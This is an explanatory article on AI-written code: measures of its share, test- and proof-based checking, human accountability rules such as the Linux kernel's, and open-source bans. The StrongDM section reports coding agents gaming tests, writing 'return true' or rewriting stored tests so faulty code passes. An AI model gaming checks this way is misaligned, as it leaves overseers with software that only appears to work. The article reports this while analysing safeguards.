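The kind of work may explain part of this. Robbes and colleagues classified 790 Claude Code commits and found that 36% added features and 7% were chores, such as updating the outside code a project relies on. In an earlier study of human commits, 17% added features and 31% were chores. A mature project has many chores, and simpler bots already handle some of them. But the evidence is mixed. Khosravani and Mockus found that Claude Code's commits were more likely than human commits in the same projects to mention fixing bugs. They also found that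 the agent Devin appeared to do mostly features in its pull requests but mostly fixes in its direct commits.

The cost of agents and project rules probably also affect these shares. Agents are expensive to run, and Robbes and colleagues point out that employers often pay for them at work, while volunteers may have to pay for their own. Some open-source projects also restrict or ban AI contributions, which gives contributors a reason to avoid agents or not mention using them. The low shares in critical projects therefore reflect both caution and agent use that left no trace, but nobody has worked out how much of each.

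### Five shares for one firm

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of projects. In this invented example, a firm merges 100 pull requests in a month, adding 10,000 lines of code. Agents drafted 45 of the pull requests, which contain 6,000 lines, but only 30 of those 45 carry a trace of the agent. People replaced 1,500 of the agents' lines with 1,500 of their own before the merge. Autocomplete wrote 800 of the 4,000 lines in the other 55 pull requests.

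| What the firm counts | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with an agent trace | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| All pull requests that agents drafted | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Lines in the agents' first drafts | 6,000 of 10,000 | 60% |
| Agents' lines still there at the merge | 4,500 of 10,000 | 45% |
| Those lines plus autocomplete | 5,300 of 10,000 | 53% |

All five are correct. An outside researcher would find 30%, and the firm's chief executive could truthfully announce 60%. GitHub's *Octoverse* figure would fall between 30% and 45%, depending on how many of the unmarked drafts GitHub could detect. A perfect classifier run on the merged code would give 53%, because it detects AI-written code from any tool.

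The two 45% figures match only by coincidence. If people had replaced 3,000 of the agents' lines instead of 1,500, the agents' share of merged lines would have been 30%, but their share of pull requests drafted would still have been 45%. The agents drafted 45% of the pull requests but 60% of the first-draft lines because their pull requests averaged 133 lines and the others about 73.

Company and survey percentages vary for the same reasons. DX excludes code with major human rewrites, so its definition is closest to the fourth row. Sonar's wording is closer to the fifth because it includes code that AI "significantly assisted".

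### What nobody has measured

All these figures describe new or changed code, and none measures AI's share of all the software now running. That share must be much smaller, because most of that software predates these tools. Khosravani and Mockus's sample includes the Microsoft .NET runtime, which runs programs built on the .NET platform. The project's history went back about 24 years before anyone added a Copilot configuration file. Even if agents wrote every change to such a project from now on, the older code would remain until someone replaced it. Measuring AI's share of running software would require access to private code in banks, cars and factories, and a way to tell which parts of it are still in use.

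There is also no good figure for how much AI-written code people merge without reading. Amplifying comes closest by checking merged agent pull requests for a record of review, but such a record doesn't show how closely anyone read the code, and a developer working alone may read every line without leaving a record.

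## The case for relying on tests and other checks instead of reading the code

Some engineers think people can stop reading AI-written code, even in serious projects, as long as other checks show that it works. They point out that programmers already depend on a lot of code they have never read. A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, and hardly anyone looks at those instructions. Most programs also use libraries, which are code that strangers wrote, and programmers usually read only the documentation. Willison relies on the same idea when he compares Claude Code to another team's image-resizing service.

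Reading has also become the slowest step. An agent can draft a change in ten minutes, and a colleague may need an hour to understand it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviewed 50 documents about how teams and toolmakers are responding to coding agents, and 35 of them mentioned a shortage of review capacity. The paper also cites Faros AI, a company that sells analytics on software teams. Faros compared the periods when each organisation used AI least and most. In the periods of highest use, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and teams merged 31% more pull requests without review.

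People who hold this position would rather spend their time on specifications (exact statements of what the software should do), tests, and monitoring the running software than on reading code. Rerunning a test after each later change takes almost no effort, while a reader has to go through the code again.

Of the 44 documents in Treude and Baltes' collection that take a position on pull requests, only one supports dropping both pull requests and human review. Zed, which makes a code editor, has dropped only pull requests, and only in the repository of Delta, its tool for working with agents. Sobo (2026) announced this in mid-September in *Replacing Pull Requests with Delta*. Zed had turned pull requests off the week before, and 33 people had since made 570 changes to the main codebase, about 17 each.

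People still review code in Delta. A reviewer joins the conversation in which the agent wrote the code, asks why it made a particular choice, and can request a revision there. Delta shows every diff in full, according to Zed's *Introducing Delta* (2026). Sobo objects that pull requests show a reviewer the code without the decisions behind it, so Zed is trying to make reading code easier rather than eliminate it. He doesn't say how many of the 570 changes a second person reviewed, and Treude and Baltes found no measurements of whether any of the proposed alternatives improves review.

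### A team that doesn't read its code

StrongDM has gone much further than Zed. It sells security software that controls who can get into a company's servers and databases, so it is a surprising place to stop reading code. Justin McCarthy, its chief technology officer, started an AI team there with two colleagues in July 2025. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, says the team's rules forbid people to write or review any of the code. According to StrongDM, people define what the system should do, the situations it must handle and its constraints, and agents then write and test the code until it works.

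Willison, who saw a demonstration, linked the team's approach to the "Dark Factory", Dan Shapiro's name for the level of AI adoption at which nobody looks at the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* traces the name to factories where robots work without lights. McCarthy thinks the approach became possible in late 2024. Earlier models accumulated errors during long tasks until the program collapsed, but with a new version of Claude 3.5 that October, long runs began to improve the code.

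The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough, because agents took shortcuts such as writing "return true". Suppose a function should check whether a user is allowed to open a database, but the test tries only a user who is allowed. A function that always returns true will pass the test and let everybody in. An agent can also rewrite a test stored in the codebase so that faulty code passes.

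McCarthy's team therefore wrote scenarios, each describing a user's task from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. An LLM judges the results. The team's main measure is "satisfaction", the share of runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working imitations of six services its software depends on, including Slack and the login service Okta. The team can make these imitations fail in ways that would be dangerous or impossible to try on the real services.

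All this is expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which comes to about $250,000 a year.

McCarthy's account shows that a company can develop software this way, but not how reliable or secure the software is. He gives no counts of faults, outages or security holes, and he doesn't say which of StrongDM's products contain the code or how many customers rely on it. The satisfaction score also seems a poor measure of security. A score of 99.9% would be excellent for a calendar, but an access system with that score would still be insecure if the other 0.1% of runs let a dismissed employee back in.

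### The C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, has published a much fuller record of what agents can build when tests guide them. In early 2026 he had 16 agents write a C compiler, and he released the code with a list of its faults. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes running each agent in a loop, so that it chose a new task whenever it finished one. The agents shared a codebase and claimed tasks by writing small files, which kept two of them from doing the same job.

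Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He warns that the tests must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude "will solve the wrong problem". He gathered existing compiler test suites, watched for mistakes the agents made, and designed new tests to catch them. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on every commit.

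The method stalled when the agents reached the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling it was a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established C compiler whose output he could treat as correct. The test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and the test could narrow the search by recompiling some of them with GCC. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

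After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It could build the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, the game Doom, and a working Linux kernel for three families of chips. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini also lists its faults:

- It could not produce compact enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86, the chip family in most PCs and servers. That code came to over 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so the compiler called GCC for this stage.
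- Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of building a program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration.
- It failed to build some projects and could not simply replace an ordinary compiler.
- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off.
- Its own code was reasonable but well below an expert's standard.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these and often failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking what already worked. These are limits of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But passing tests had not made the code easy to change, which matters a lot in a project that has to last. Judging the code's quality also required a person to read it. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed it and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner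 concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the implementation.

A compiler also suits this method unusually well. C has a written standard, large test suites already existed, and the agents could get the right answer from GCC whenever they needed one. A team replacing an old system can use that system as a reference in the same way, but no such reference exists for a new payment service. Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to test their security, worries about programmers "deploying software they've never personally verified" and doesn't argue that people can stop checking.

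### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every case, whereas a test tries only particular examples. Someone states a property as a precise theorem about the program, for example that no input below a certain size makes it crash. A person or an AI then writes a proof, and a separate program called a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, so nobody needs to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

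The gain over testing is large because tests can rarely cover every possible input. Even a 16-byte input has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 10²² years to test them all.

Proofs used to take experts years, so very few projects had them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to see if they crash. The researchers automatically turned existing OSS-Fuzz tests into formal specifications for Claude to prove, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).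 The proofs total about 180 million lines, or around 33 for each machine instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The guarantees don't rule out every bug in these libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out most of their limits. One of the failures they cover is a failed assertion, which stops the program when a condition in the code turns out to be false.

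| | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whatever 239 tests reach in the 123 libraries | Other parts of the libraries, and the programs that use them |
| Inputs | Under 64 MB | 64 MB and above |
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that cause none of these |
| Machine | Single-threaded programs on a model of RISC-V chips and Linux | Other chips, multi-threaded programs, and any errors in the model |

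The third row matters most for the argument about reading the code. A decompression library could return the wrong contents every time and still satisfy a proof that it never crashes. In one case, Claude was able to prove something stronger because a published standard existed. It showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression method conforms to that standard.

The restriction to RISC-V, a chip design much less common than x86, may not last. A week later, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reported a proof covering everything a Linux program does as it runs on x86. Both projects prove properties of the compiled program, so a compiler bug cannot make the code that runs differ from the code that was verified.

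Other proofs leave more out. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten agents built and proved correct. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes test results showing no memory errors in the program's own code over 105 million runs. The tests did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the supporting software that the program needs to run. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about proof but isn't much reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people mean such different things by it.

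### What a check can miss

A check can confirm only the rules that someone wrote into it. The payment function that charges a customer twice when a reply is lost would pass any proof that the code never crashes, because the second charge doesn't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls faults like this logic bugs. They break rules that the developers never stated, and they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

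Even when somebody writes the rule down, it may be the wrong rule. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that had to translate a deliberately false step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", into formal language. The correct value is 5 × 3² = 45. The AI added the assumption that *x* was a natural number, but no natural number gives 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

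The same can happen with software. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they argue that a proof alone isn't enough.

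Attempting a proof is a good way to find bugs. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, reportedly used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalise one of Anthropic's toolkits, and got 16 pull requests fixing real faults. But if a proof is to replace reading the code, somebody has to read the specification. This can save a lot of work, because a specification such as "Never charge the same request twice" is much shorter than the code that carries it out, and it stays the same if an agent rewrites that code.

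Comparing coding agents to compilers has a related weakness. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a mechanical translator follows fixed rules, so fixing one rule corrects every program it affects, whereas correcting an LLM's output fixes only that output. They are discussing translating code into formal models, but the same is true of turning a request into code. A popular compiler also has many users who run into its bugs, while nobody has yet used a change that an agent has just written.

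Withholding tests from the agent, as StrongDM does with its scenarios, partly addresses the worry about cheating, because an agent can't tailor its code to a test it hasn't seen. These tests can't check a rule that nobody thought of, but a second agent that reviews the code might notice that the rule is missing. Carlini had one agent criticise the compiler's design and another merge duplicated code. Anthropic found that fairly simple ways of asking LLMs to look for logic bugs worked better than elaborate ones.

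A reviewing agent adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first agent. Two agents that each miss a tenth of all faults will together miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still a tenth if they miss the same faults. Aktagon's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises this objection to StrongDM, where the same kind of AI writes the code and judges it. Using models from different companies should help, but their errors may still be related. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, LLM judges missed a quarter of the failures in specifications that other LLMs had written.

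Teams can also limit the damage by releasing a change gradually. If the payment service sent only 1% of its million daily payments through the new function, the fault would overcharge about one customer a day instead of 100. The team could switch back as soon as it noticed, but it would notice only if a customer complained or something compared charges with orders. Gradual release helps less with security holes, because they may cause no visible trouble until an attacker finds them, and by then everyone may have the new version.

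## The case for AI writing the code and a person answering for every change

Many engineers are happy for AI to write nearly all the code if someone who understands each change approves it and answers for it. Willison's rule of committing nothing he can't explain is one version of this position, which is common in open source. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. About 83% of the policies permit or encourage AI-written code, and 67% require a high level of human involvement, such as testing the change and being able to explain it, so at least half do both. Around 43% explicitly hold the contributor accountable, and none waives accountability. However, the team found policies in only about one in eight of the popular projects, so these percentages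 don't describe open source as a whole.

### Why someone should understand each change

Software sometimes fails when nobody has time to study it. Suppose a payment service starts rejecting cards at three in the morning, an hour after a release. Switching back to the old version may not help if the new one has already altered customers' records. An engineer who understood the change may remember that it altered the records and know where to look. If nobody understood it, the team has to start by reading the code while customers can't pay.

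An agent can read the code faster than the engineer, though, and may well find the fault. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that an AI able to find a bug can also fix it in all but rare cases. But someone still has to decide whether to put the agent's fix into a live payment system, and a person who has never understood the code can judge the fix only by whether it seems to work.

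People also know requirements that nobody has written down. For example, an accountant may once have told the team that invoice numbers must have no gaps, and an agent rewriting the numbering won't have that information. Writing the rule down for the agent and adding a test would be better than relying on memory, but people often remember such a rule only when they see a change that breaks it.

Tests also miss design faults, because they check what a program does and not how easily someone can change it later. Suppose an agent copies the rule for calculating a discount into five files, and every test passes. A year later the rule changes, somebody updates only four of the files, and some customers pay the wrong price. A reviewer who knew the codebase would probably have asked for a single copy.

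A named person who must answer for a change is more likely to check it for such problems, because a colleague will call them if the code fails. An AI agent has nothing comparable to lose. Still, people can sign off on changes they don't understand, and even experts who study the code miss things.

### Cloudflare's OAuth library

In early 2025, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, applied this approach to a security-critical OAuth library. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one app limited access to an account held elsewhere without sharing a password. Cloudflare's library handles the side that grants access. According to Cloudflare, it manages all the tokens (digital keys) and gives the rest of the program the details of users it has already authenticated. A fault in the library could let strangers into any service that relies on it.

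Claude wrote most of the library. Kenton Varda, the engineer behind it, had expected terrible code that he could laugh at. He wrote in the project's README, which gregorywegory copied to a forum, that Cloudflare's engineers reviewed Claude's output thoroughly, especially for security and compliance with the relevant standards. They made many improvements, mostly by prompting Claude again. Varda insisted this was not vibe coding, because security experts had checked every line against the standards.

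Cloudflare published the prompts along with the commits, so outsiders can see how much correction Claude needed. Almost every feature took repeated refinement, as duncan.dev's *Cloudflare’s OAuth provider written by Claude* notes. The engineers' work had mostly shifted from writing code to finding problems in Claude's code and asking for improvements.

Even so, Varda estimated that the library took a few days with AI instead of several weeks or even months, in comments that Willison (2025) reproduced. He called the library "a pretty ideal use case" because it implemented a well-known standard on a well-known platform. AI had saved him little time on the Workers Runtime, the software that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network, but people who knew that codebase less well told him it helped them a lot. If this is typical, AI often saves the most time for the people who are least able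 to check its work.

The review missed a serious vulnerability. When a user agrees to give an app access, the library sends the user's browser back to the app with a short-lived code, which the app exchanges for a token. The app's request for access includes a return address, `redirect_uri`, which the library should check against the addresses the app registered in advance. *Reviewing Cloudflare's AI coded Workers OAuth Provider* describes how the library didn't check this properly until Cloudflare fixed it. An attacker could have sent someone a link containing the attacker's own address. If the victim approved the request, the code would have gone to the attacker, who might then have used it to get into the victim's account. A test with an unregistered address would have revealed the problem, which wouldn't have shown up in normal use.

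The original mistake could have been Claude's or an engineer's. Either way, the engineers had compared the code with the standards and still released it without an adequate version of a check that those standards require. Programmers who write OAuth code by hand make mistakes too, so a single library can't show whether AI with expert review is more or less safe than writing by hand. It does show that a careful review by qualified people can miss a basic security requirement in a published standard.

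### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel's developers have made human responsibility a written rule. Contributors submit changes as patches, and the maintainers of each part of the kernel decide which to accept. At a summit in 2025, the maintainers agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The resulting policy came out with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

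Every kernel patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. Under the current policy, an AI agent must not add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility for the code.

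A second document, Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers disclosure. It applies when a tool created a meaningful amount of the patch, and exempts small aids such as spelling correction and simple autocomplete. Contributors must be open about where the content came from, and the document suggests that they give:

- the tools they used;
- the prompts, or a summary of them after a long session;
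- the parts of the patch that the tools affected;
- how they tested the result.

Contributors must also understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patches without reviewing them in detail. Maintainers can also ask for an explanation or extra testing, or give AI-generated patches lower priority than human-written ones.

The policy no longer requires or mentions the "Assisted-by" tag, which contributors originally had to add to AI-assisted commits to name the model. Corbet (2026) recalled that the tag was meant to let developers find a model's commits if a court ruled against the model on copyright, or if it turned out to introduce a certain kind of security fault more often. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) had the tag shortened to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and were of little use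 to developers. In October, the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed removing the tag. About 10% of the 18,533 commits he counted in Linux 7.3 carried it, but developers believed that AI use was much more common, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Some contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it out on purpose.

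LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when terrible defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether an LLM wrote the code. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they agreed that this can go in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of the permanent description of the change. The loss is probably modest, since a missing tag never proved that a person had written the code. But outside researchers will find it harder to count AI use in the kernel.

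Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, cares more about whether developers understand their code than about which tools they use. He mocked the idea of banning AI for particular tasks by suggesting that the project forbid compilers too.

### When the number of changes doubles

The kernel's policy doesn't give maintainers more time to read. In November 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes, a longtime reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code, announced that he would stop reviewing patches outside the areas he maintains. In a message quoted in TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*, he explained that AI-generated patches were arriving too fast. He also complained that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. "Slop" is a common term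 for low-quality AI output produced in bulk.

Stoakes at least made the problem visible. A reviewer with ten hours a week for 20 patches can spend half an hour on each. If 40 patches arrive, she can let 20 wait, work another ten hours, or spend only 15 minutes on each. Only the last option avoids both a backlog and longer hours, and the shorter reviews are hard to notice because an approval looks the same after 15 minutes as after 30. If reviewers take the time they need, review limits how much faster AI can make a team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change used to take eight hours to write and one hour to review, and that an agent now drafts it in ten minutes. The total falls from 540 minutes to 70, so the team could produce nearly eight times as much. But the programmer used to learn how the code worked during those eight hours. If she now needs two hours to understand the agent's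 draft before her colleague reviews it, the total is 190 minutes and the team produces less than three times as much. That would still be a large gain, but a team that expects the eightfold increase is counting on her to approve code she hasn't had time to understand.

Approving code is much easier than understanding it, especially if the code looks good. AI-written code usually has sensible names, tidy formatting and helpful comments. When a person wrote the code, these were weak signs of care, but an LLM produces them whether or not the code is right. A reviewer can agree with every line without asking what is missing, which may be how experts approve code that lacks a security check.

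Someone who understands a change can predict what it will do in a situation they haven't been shown. For example, a reviewer could ask what the function that records a payment will do if the reply is lost and the app sends the request again. Someone who merely found the code plausible will have to go back and look. Kernel maintainers can ask contributors such questions, but a contributor could paste in an AI's answer. This is one reason to want human replies, and 28% of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied forbid AI in comments and discussions, including at some projects that welcome AI-written code.

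### How reviewers could keep up

One remedy is to limit the size and number of changes. Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, asks contributors to keep pull requests focused and to have no more than three open at a time. Docusaurus, which builds documentation websites, had received unrequested, obviously AI-generated features of 1,000 lines, and now requires contributors to get the team's approval before proposing a significant change. This lets the team reject a bad design before reading the code. Splitting a large change into ten small ones helps less, because reviewers still have to read the same amount of code and may notice a design fault only when they look at all ten together.

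Reviewers can also spend more time on riskier code. The amount of generated code is a poor guide to risk, although under the kernel's guidelines contributors should expect more scrutiny when a tool generated more of a patch. Cloudflare's vulnerability involved a single check, while hundreds of lines that draw an internal chart may do little harm if they are wrong. Some engineers would skip close reading of such low-risk components. But somebody has to know the system well enough to judge the risk, because a chart that can write to the payments database is not low-risk.

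An AI reviewer can make a first pass before a person looks at the change. The kernel project has introduced a review bot called Sashiko. Its developers also run several leading models on each patch to filter out problems that one model has invented, according to Posch (2026) in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* that the bot set off a dispute among kernel developers in July 2026, during which Torvalds defended AI as a useful tool. If the AI catches the simple faults, people can spend their time on the design and on whether the change is needed. But a clean report from the AI may make them read less carefully.

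AI reviewers can also add to the work by reporting bugs that aren't real. The kernel's policy therefore requires an AI that finds a non-trivial bug to try to demonstrate it, write and test a fix, and list anything it couldn't test. The AI must never send a report itself. This moves much of the checking from the maintainers to the person using the AI.

Real bugs create work too, because each fix is another change that someone has to understand. In August 2026, Torvalds described unusually large test versions of Linux as part of a "new normal" and attributed the number of fixes to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reported that by November he thought the surge might have peaked. But Stoakes cut back his reviewing that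 same month.

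## The case for keeping AI-written code out of shared projects

Some open-source projects refuse AI-written code even from people who promise to check it. Their maintainers often worry less about the code than about who is sending it. A company can see over the years whether its engineers study their changes before submitting them, but an open-source maintainer may know nothing about a contributor except one pull request, which now takes very little effort to make.

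### What a pull request used to show

Until recently, a stranger usually had to spend hours or days reading a project's code before submitting a plausible change. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, writes in *Vouch* that this effort kept enough bad contributions away from his projects for more than 20 years. AI has removed most of the effort for the contributor, but the maintainer still has to read the result.

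*Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) gives the fullest argument for a ban. Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind the Zig programming language, points out that maintainers could often write a change themselves in less time than it takes to help a newcomer finish it. Zig's maintainers help anyway, because some newcomers stay, learn the code and take on large parts of the project. Cro calls this "contributor poker" because the maintainer is betting on the person rather than the first pull request.

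Suppose, with invented numbers, that each newcomer needs five hours of help, and that one in ten stays and later saves the maintainers 100 hours. Helping ten newcomers then takes 50 hours and saves 100. Now suppose another ten arrive with code from an LLM and no intention of learning the project. If the maintainers can't tell the two groups apart, they spend 100 hours helping all twenty and still save only 100. Even if every patch were correct, the project would gain only patches that its maintainers could have written faster themselves.

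Cro accepts that someone could use an LLM and still be a good contributor. But Zig already receives more pull requests than its core team can handle, so he sees no reason to bet on LLM users when plenty of other people want help. Most of the AI contributions Zig received were also bad. Some didn't compile, and some first-time contributors sent 10,000 lines. Other submissions looked fine until the maintainers asked questions and got an LLM's mistaken answers. Zig's *Code of Conduct* forbids LLM output in code and prose, and even forbids using LLMs to correct spelling or find bugs.

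This argument suits a project with more newcomers than it can help, but not one with a single tired maintainer and no volunteers. Cro gives no figures on whether people who use AI are less likely to stay. Some people may learn faster with AI, and Ghostty's contributor guide suggests questioning an agent about the codebase until you understand your change. A narrower rule could preserve tasks for beginners to practise on without banning AI everywhere. Hora and colleagues found a policy revision that barred AI only from tasks labelled as easy and supplied with instructions, which newcomers often try first.

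### Who owns the code

Gentoo, a version of Linux, has banned AI contributions. Górny, the developer who proposed the ban, listed copyright as his first concern. Companies train LLMs on huge amounts of copyrighted material, so a model might produce code that Gentoo can't legally use. He also thought LLMs were very good at generating plausible nonsense, and that Gentoo couldn't rely on every contributor to be careful. His ethical objections included energy use, layoffs and spam. The ban covers only Gentoo's own content, not the thousands of outside programs it packages, many of which may now contain AI-written code.

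Gentoo's council approved the ban unanimously on 14 April 2024, and Górny published the wording. The council can revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. Better models can resolve only the quality concerns.

NetBSD, a free operating system, added its rule a month later (NetBSD, *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, 2024). NetBSD's commit guidelines already told developers not to commit "tainted" code. Before committing someone else's code, a developer must confirm with the author that the author wrote all of it and copied nothing. Nobody can give that assurance for an LLM, which sometimes repeats parts of its training data almost word for word. Under the new rule, LLM output is therefore presumed to be tainted, and developers need written approval from the project's core team before committing it.

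QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, banned AI-written code in 2025 over a similar problem. Its contributors sign the same certificate as Linux kernel contributors. The kernel lets a person sign for AI-written code, but Berrangé argued in *define policy forbidding use of AI code generators* that nobody could credibly do so while there was no consensus on how licences apply to AI output.

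Berrangé expected QEMU's ban to be temporary and thought it best to "start strict and safe, then relax". In May 2026, Bonzini proposed relaxing it in *relax policy on AI-generated contributions*. He observed that a blanket ban had been easy to maintain when LLM output was rarely usable on its own. According to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*, his proposal would accept AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes if contributors disclose it.

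The legal risk is hard to judge. Google now generates most of its new code with AI, so it evidently accepts the risk. But Google can afford a lawsuit and can pay engineers to replace code if it loses. A volunteer project like NetBSD may not be able to do either, so caution is more reasonable for it than for a large company.

### Restricting people instead of tools

Ghostty accepts AI-written code but restricts who can submit it. The project first asked contributors to disclose AI use, and within weeks about half of its pull requests disclosed it, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. It then let outsiders submit AI contributions only for work the maintainers had already accepted as needed. In February 2026, Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that Willison (2026) described as a response to a flood of worthless AI-generated pull requests.

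A newcomer to Ghostty now has to open a discussion and explain, briefly and without AI, what they want to change and why. If a maintainer replies "!vouch", the newcomer can send pull requests. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from everyone else. People who repeatedly send bad work go on a public list of denounced users, which other projects can use to block them too.

This takes an honest newcomer a few minutes and saves the maintainer from reading code the project never wanted. However, an LLM can write a convincing introduction as easily as a patch. Shared lists could also spread one maintainer's mistake, and a person could lose access to projects they have never contributed to.

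The Ladybird browser project went further in June 2026 and stopped accepting any code from outsiders. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, explains that a large patch used to imply a lot of work, which was a reasonable sign of good faith. Ladybird's maintainers use AI every day, and Kling doesn't mind whether someone typed the code by hand. He wants the people who introduce a change to answer for it, because an attacker may need only one disguised security hole in a browser.

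OpenAI also refuses outside code for Codex, but for a different reason. Treude and Baltes quote its explanation that implementation "is comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". If maintainers can get a patch from an agent whenever they want one, an outside contributor's patch saves them little work, and a clear bug report may help them more.

Limits on contributors don't stop an attacker who has already gained the maintainers' trust. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, cites the xz backdoor (a hidden way into computers, planted in a common compression tool) and the Shai-Hulud worm. In both cases, the malicious releases came from developer accounts that the projects already trusted. The limits also make it harder to find future maintainers. Kling acknowledges that many of Ladybird's developers started by sending patches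 to projects they cared about, but Ladybird no longer accepts patches from outsiders.

### How common bans are

Bans on AI-written code are rare among popular projects. In their September 2026 study, Hora and colleagues examined 2,000 popular repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies in the study, 42 (14.9%) forbid AI-written code and 83.3% permit or encourage it. The 42 bans cover about 2% of the repositories, projects and organisations examined. Only 15 policies forbid AI in every kind of contribution.

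The 14.9% is rough. The team added 36 projects and organisations, including Zig, whose ban is unusually strict. All 36 had a policy, so the team probably chose them partly for that, and a different choice could have moved the percentage a little in either direction.

Most policies that allow AI use set conditions. Two thirds of the policies require human checking, and nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, but projects disagree about how to do so. RustPython asks contributors to name the tool and model in the commit message, while Requests, a popular Python library, tells them to remove any line that credits an LLM as co-author. A search for agent traces would therefore miss AI work in Requests even when everyone follows the rules.

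Many policies also include measures against low-quality AI submissions. Of the 188 the team found, nearly half were threats to close pull requests with little or no review, and about a fifth were threats to ban the contributor. Another 26 excluded unsupervised agents, including in projects that otherwise accept AI-written code.

Of the 92 separate AI policy files the team tracked, contributors created eight in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and half have already changed. Only 31 of the recorded edits came with a clear reason. Of those 31, eight tightened quality controls, seven concerned disclosure, and only three restricted AI use further.

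The share of policies that allow AI-written code rose from 78% in the team's earlier study to 83.3% in the new one, but this may not mean maintainers became more tolerant. The new study covers more than twice as many policies and includes agent configuration files, which are more common in projects that already use agents.

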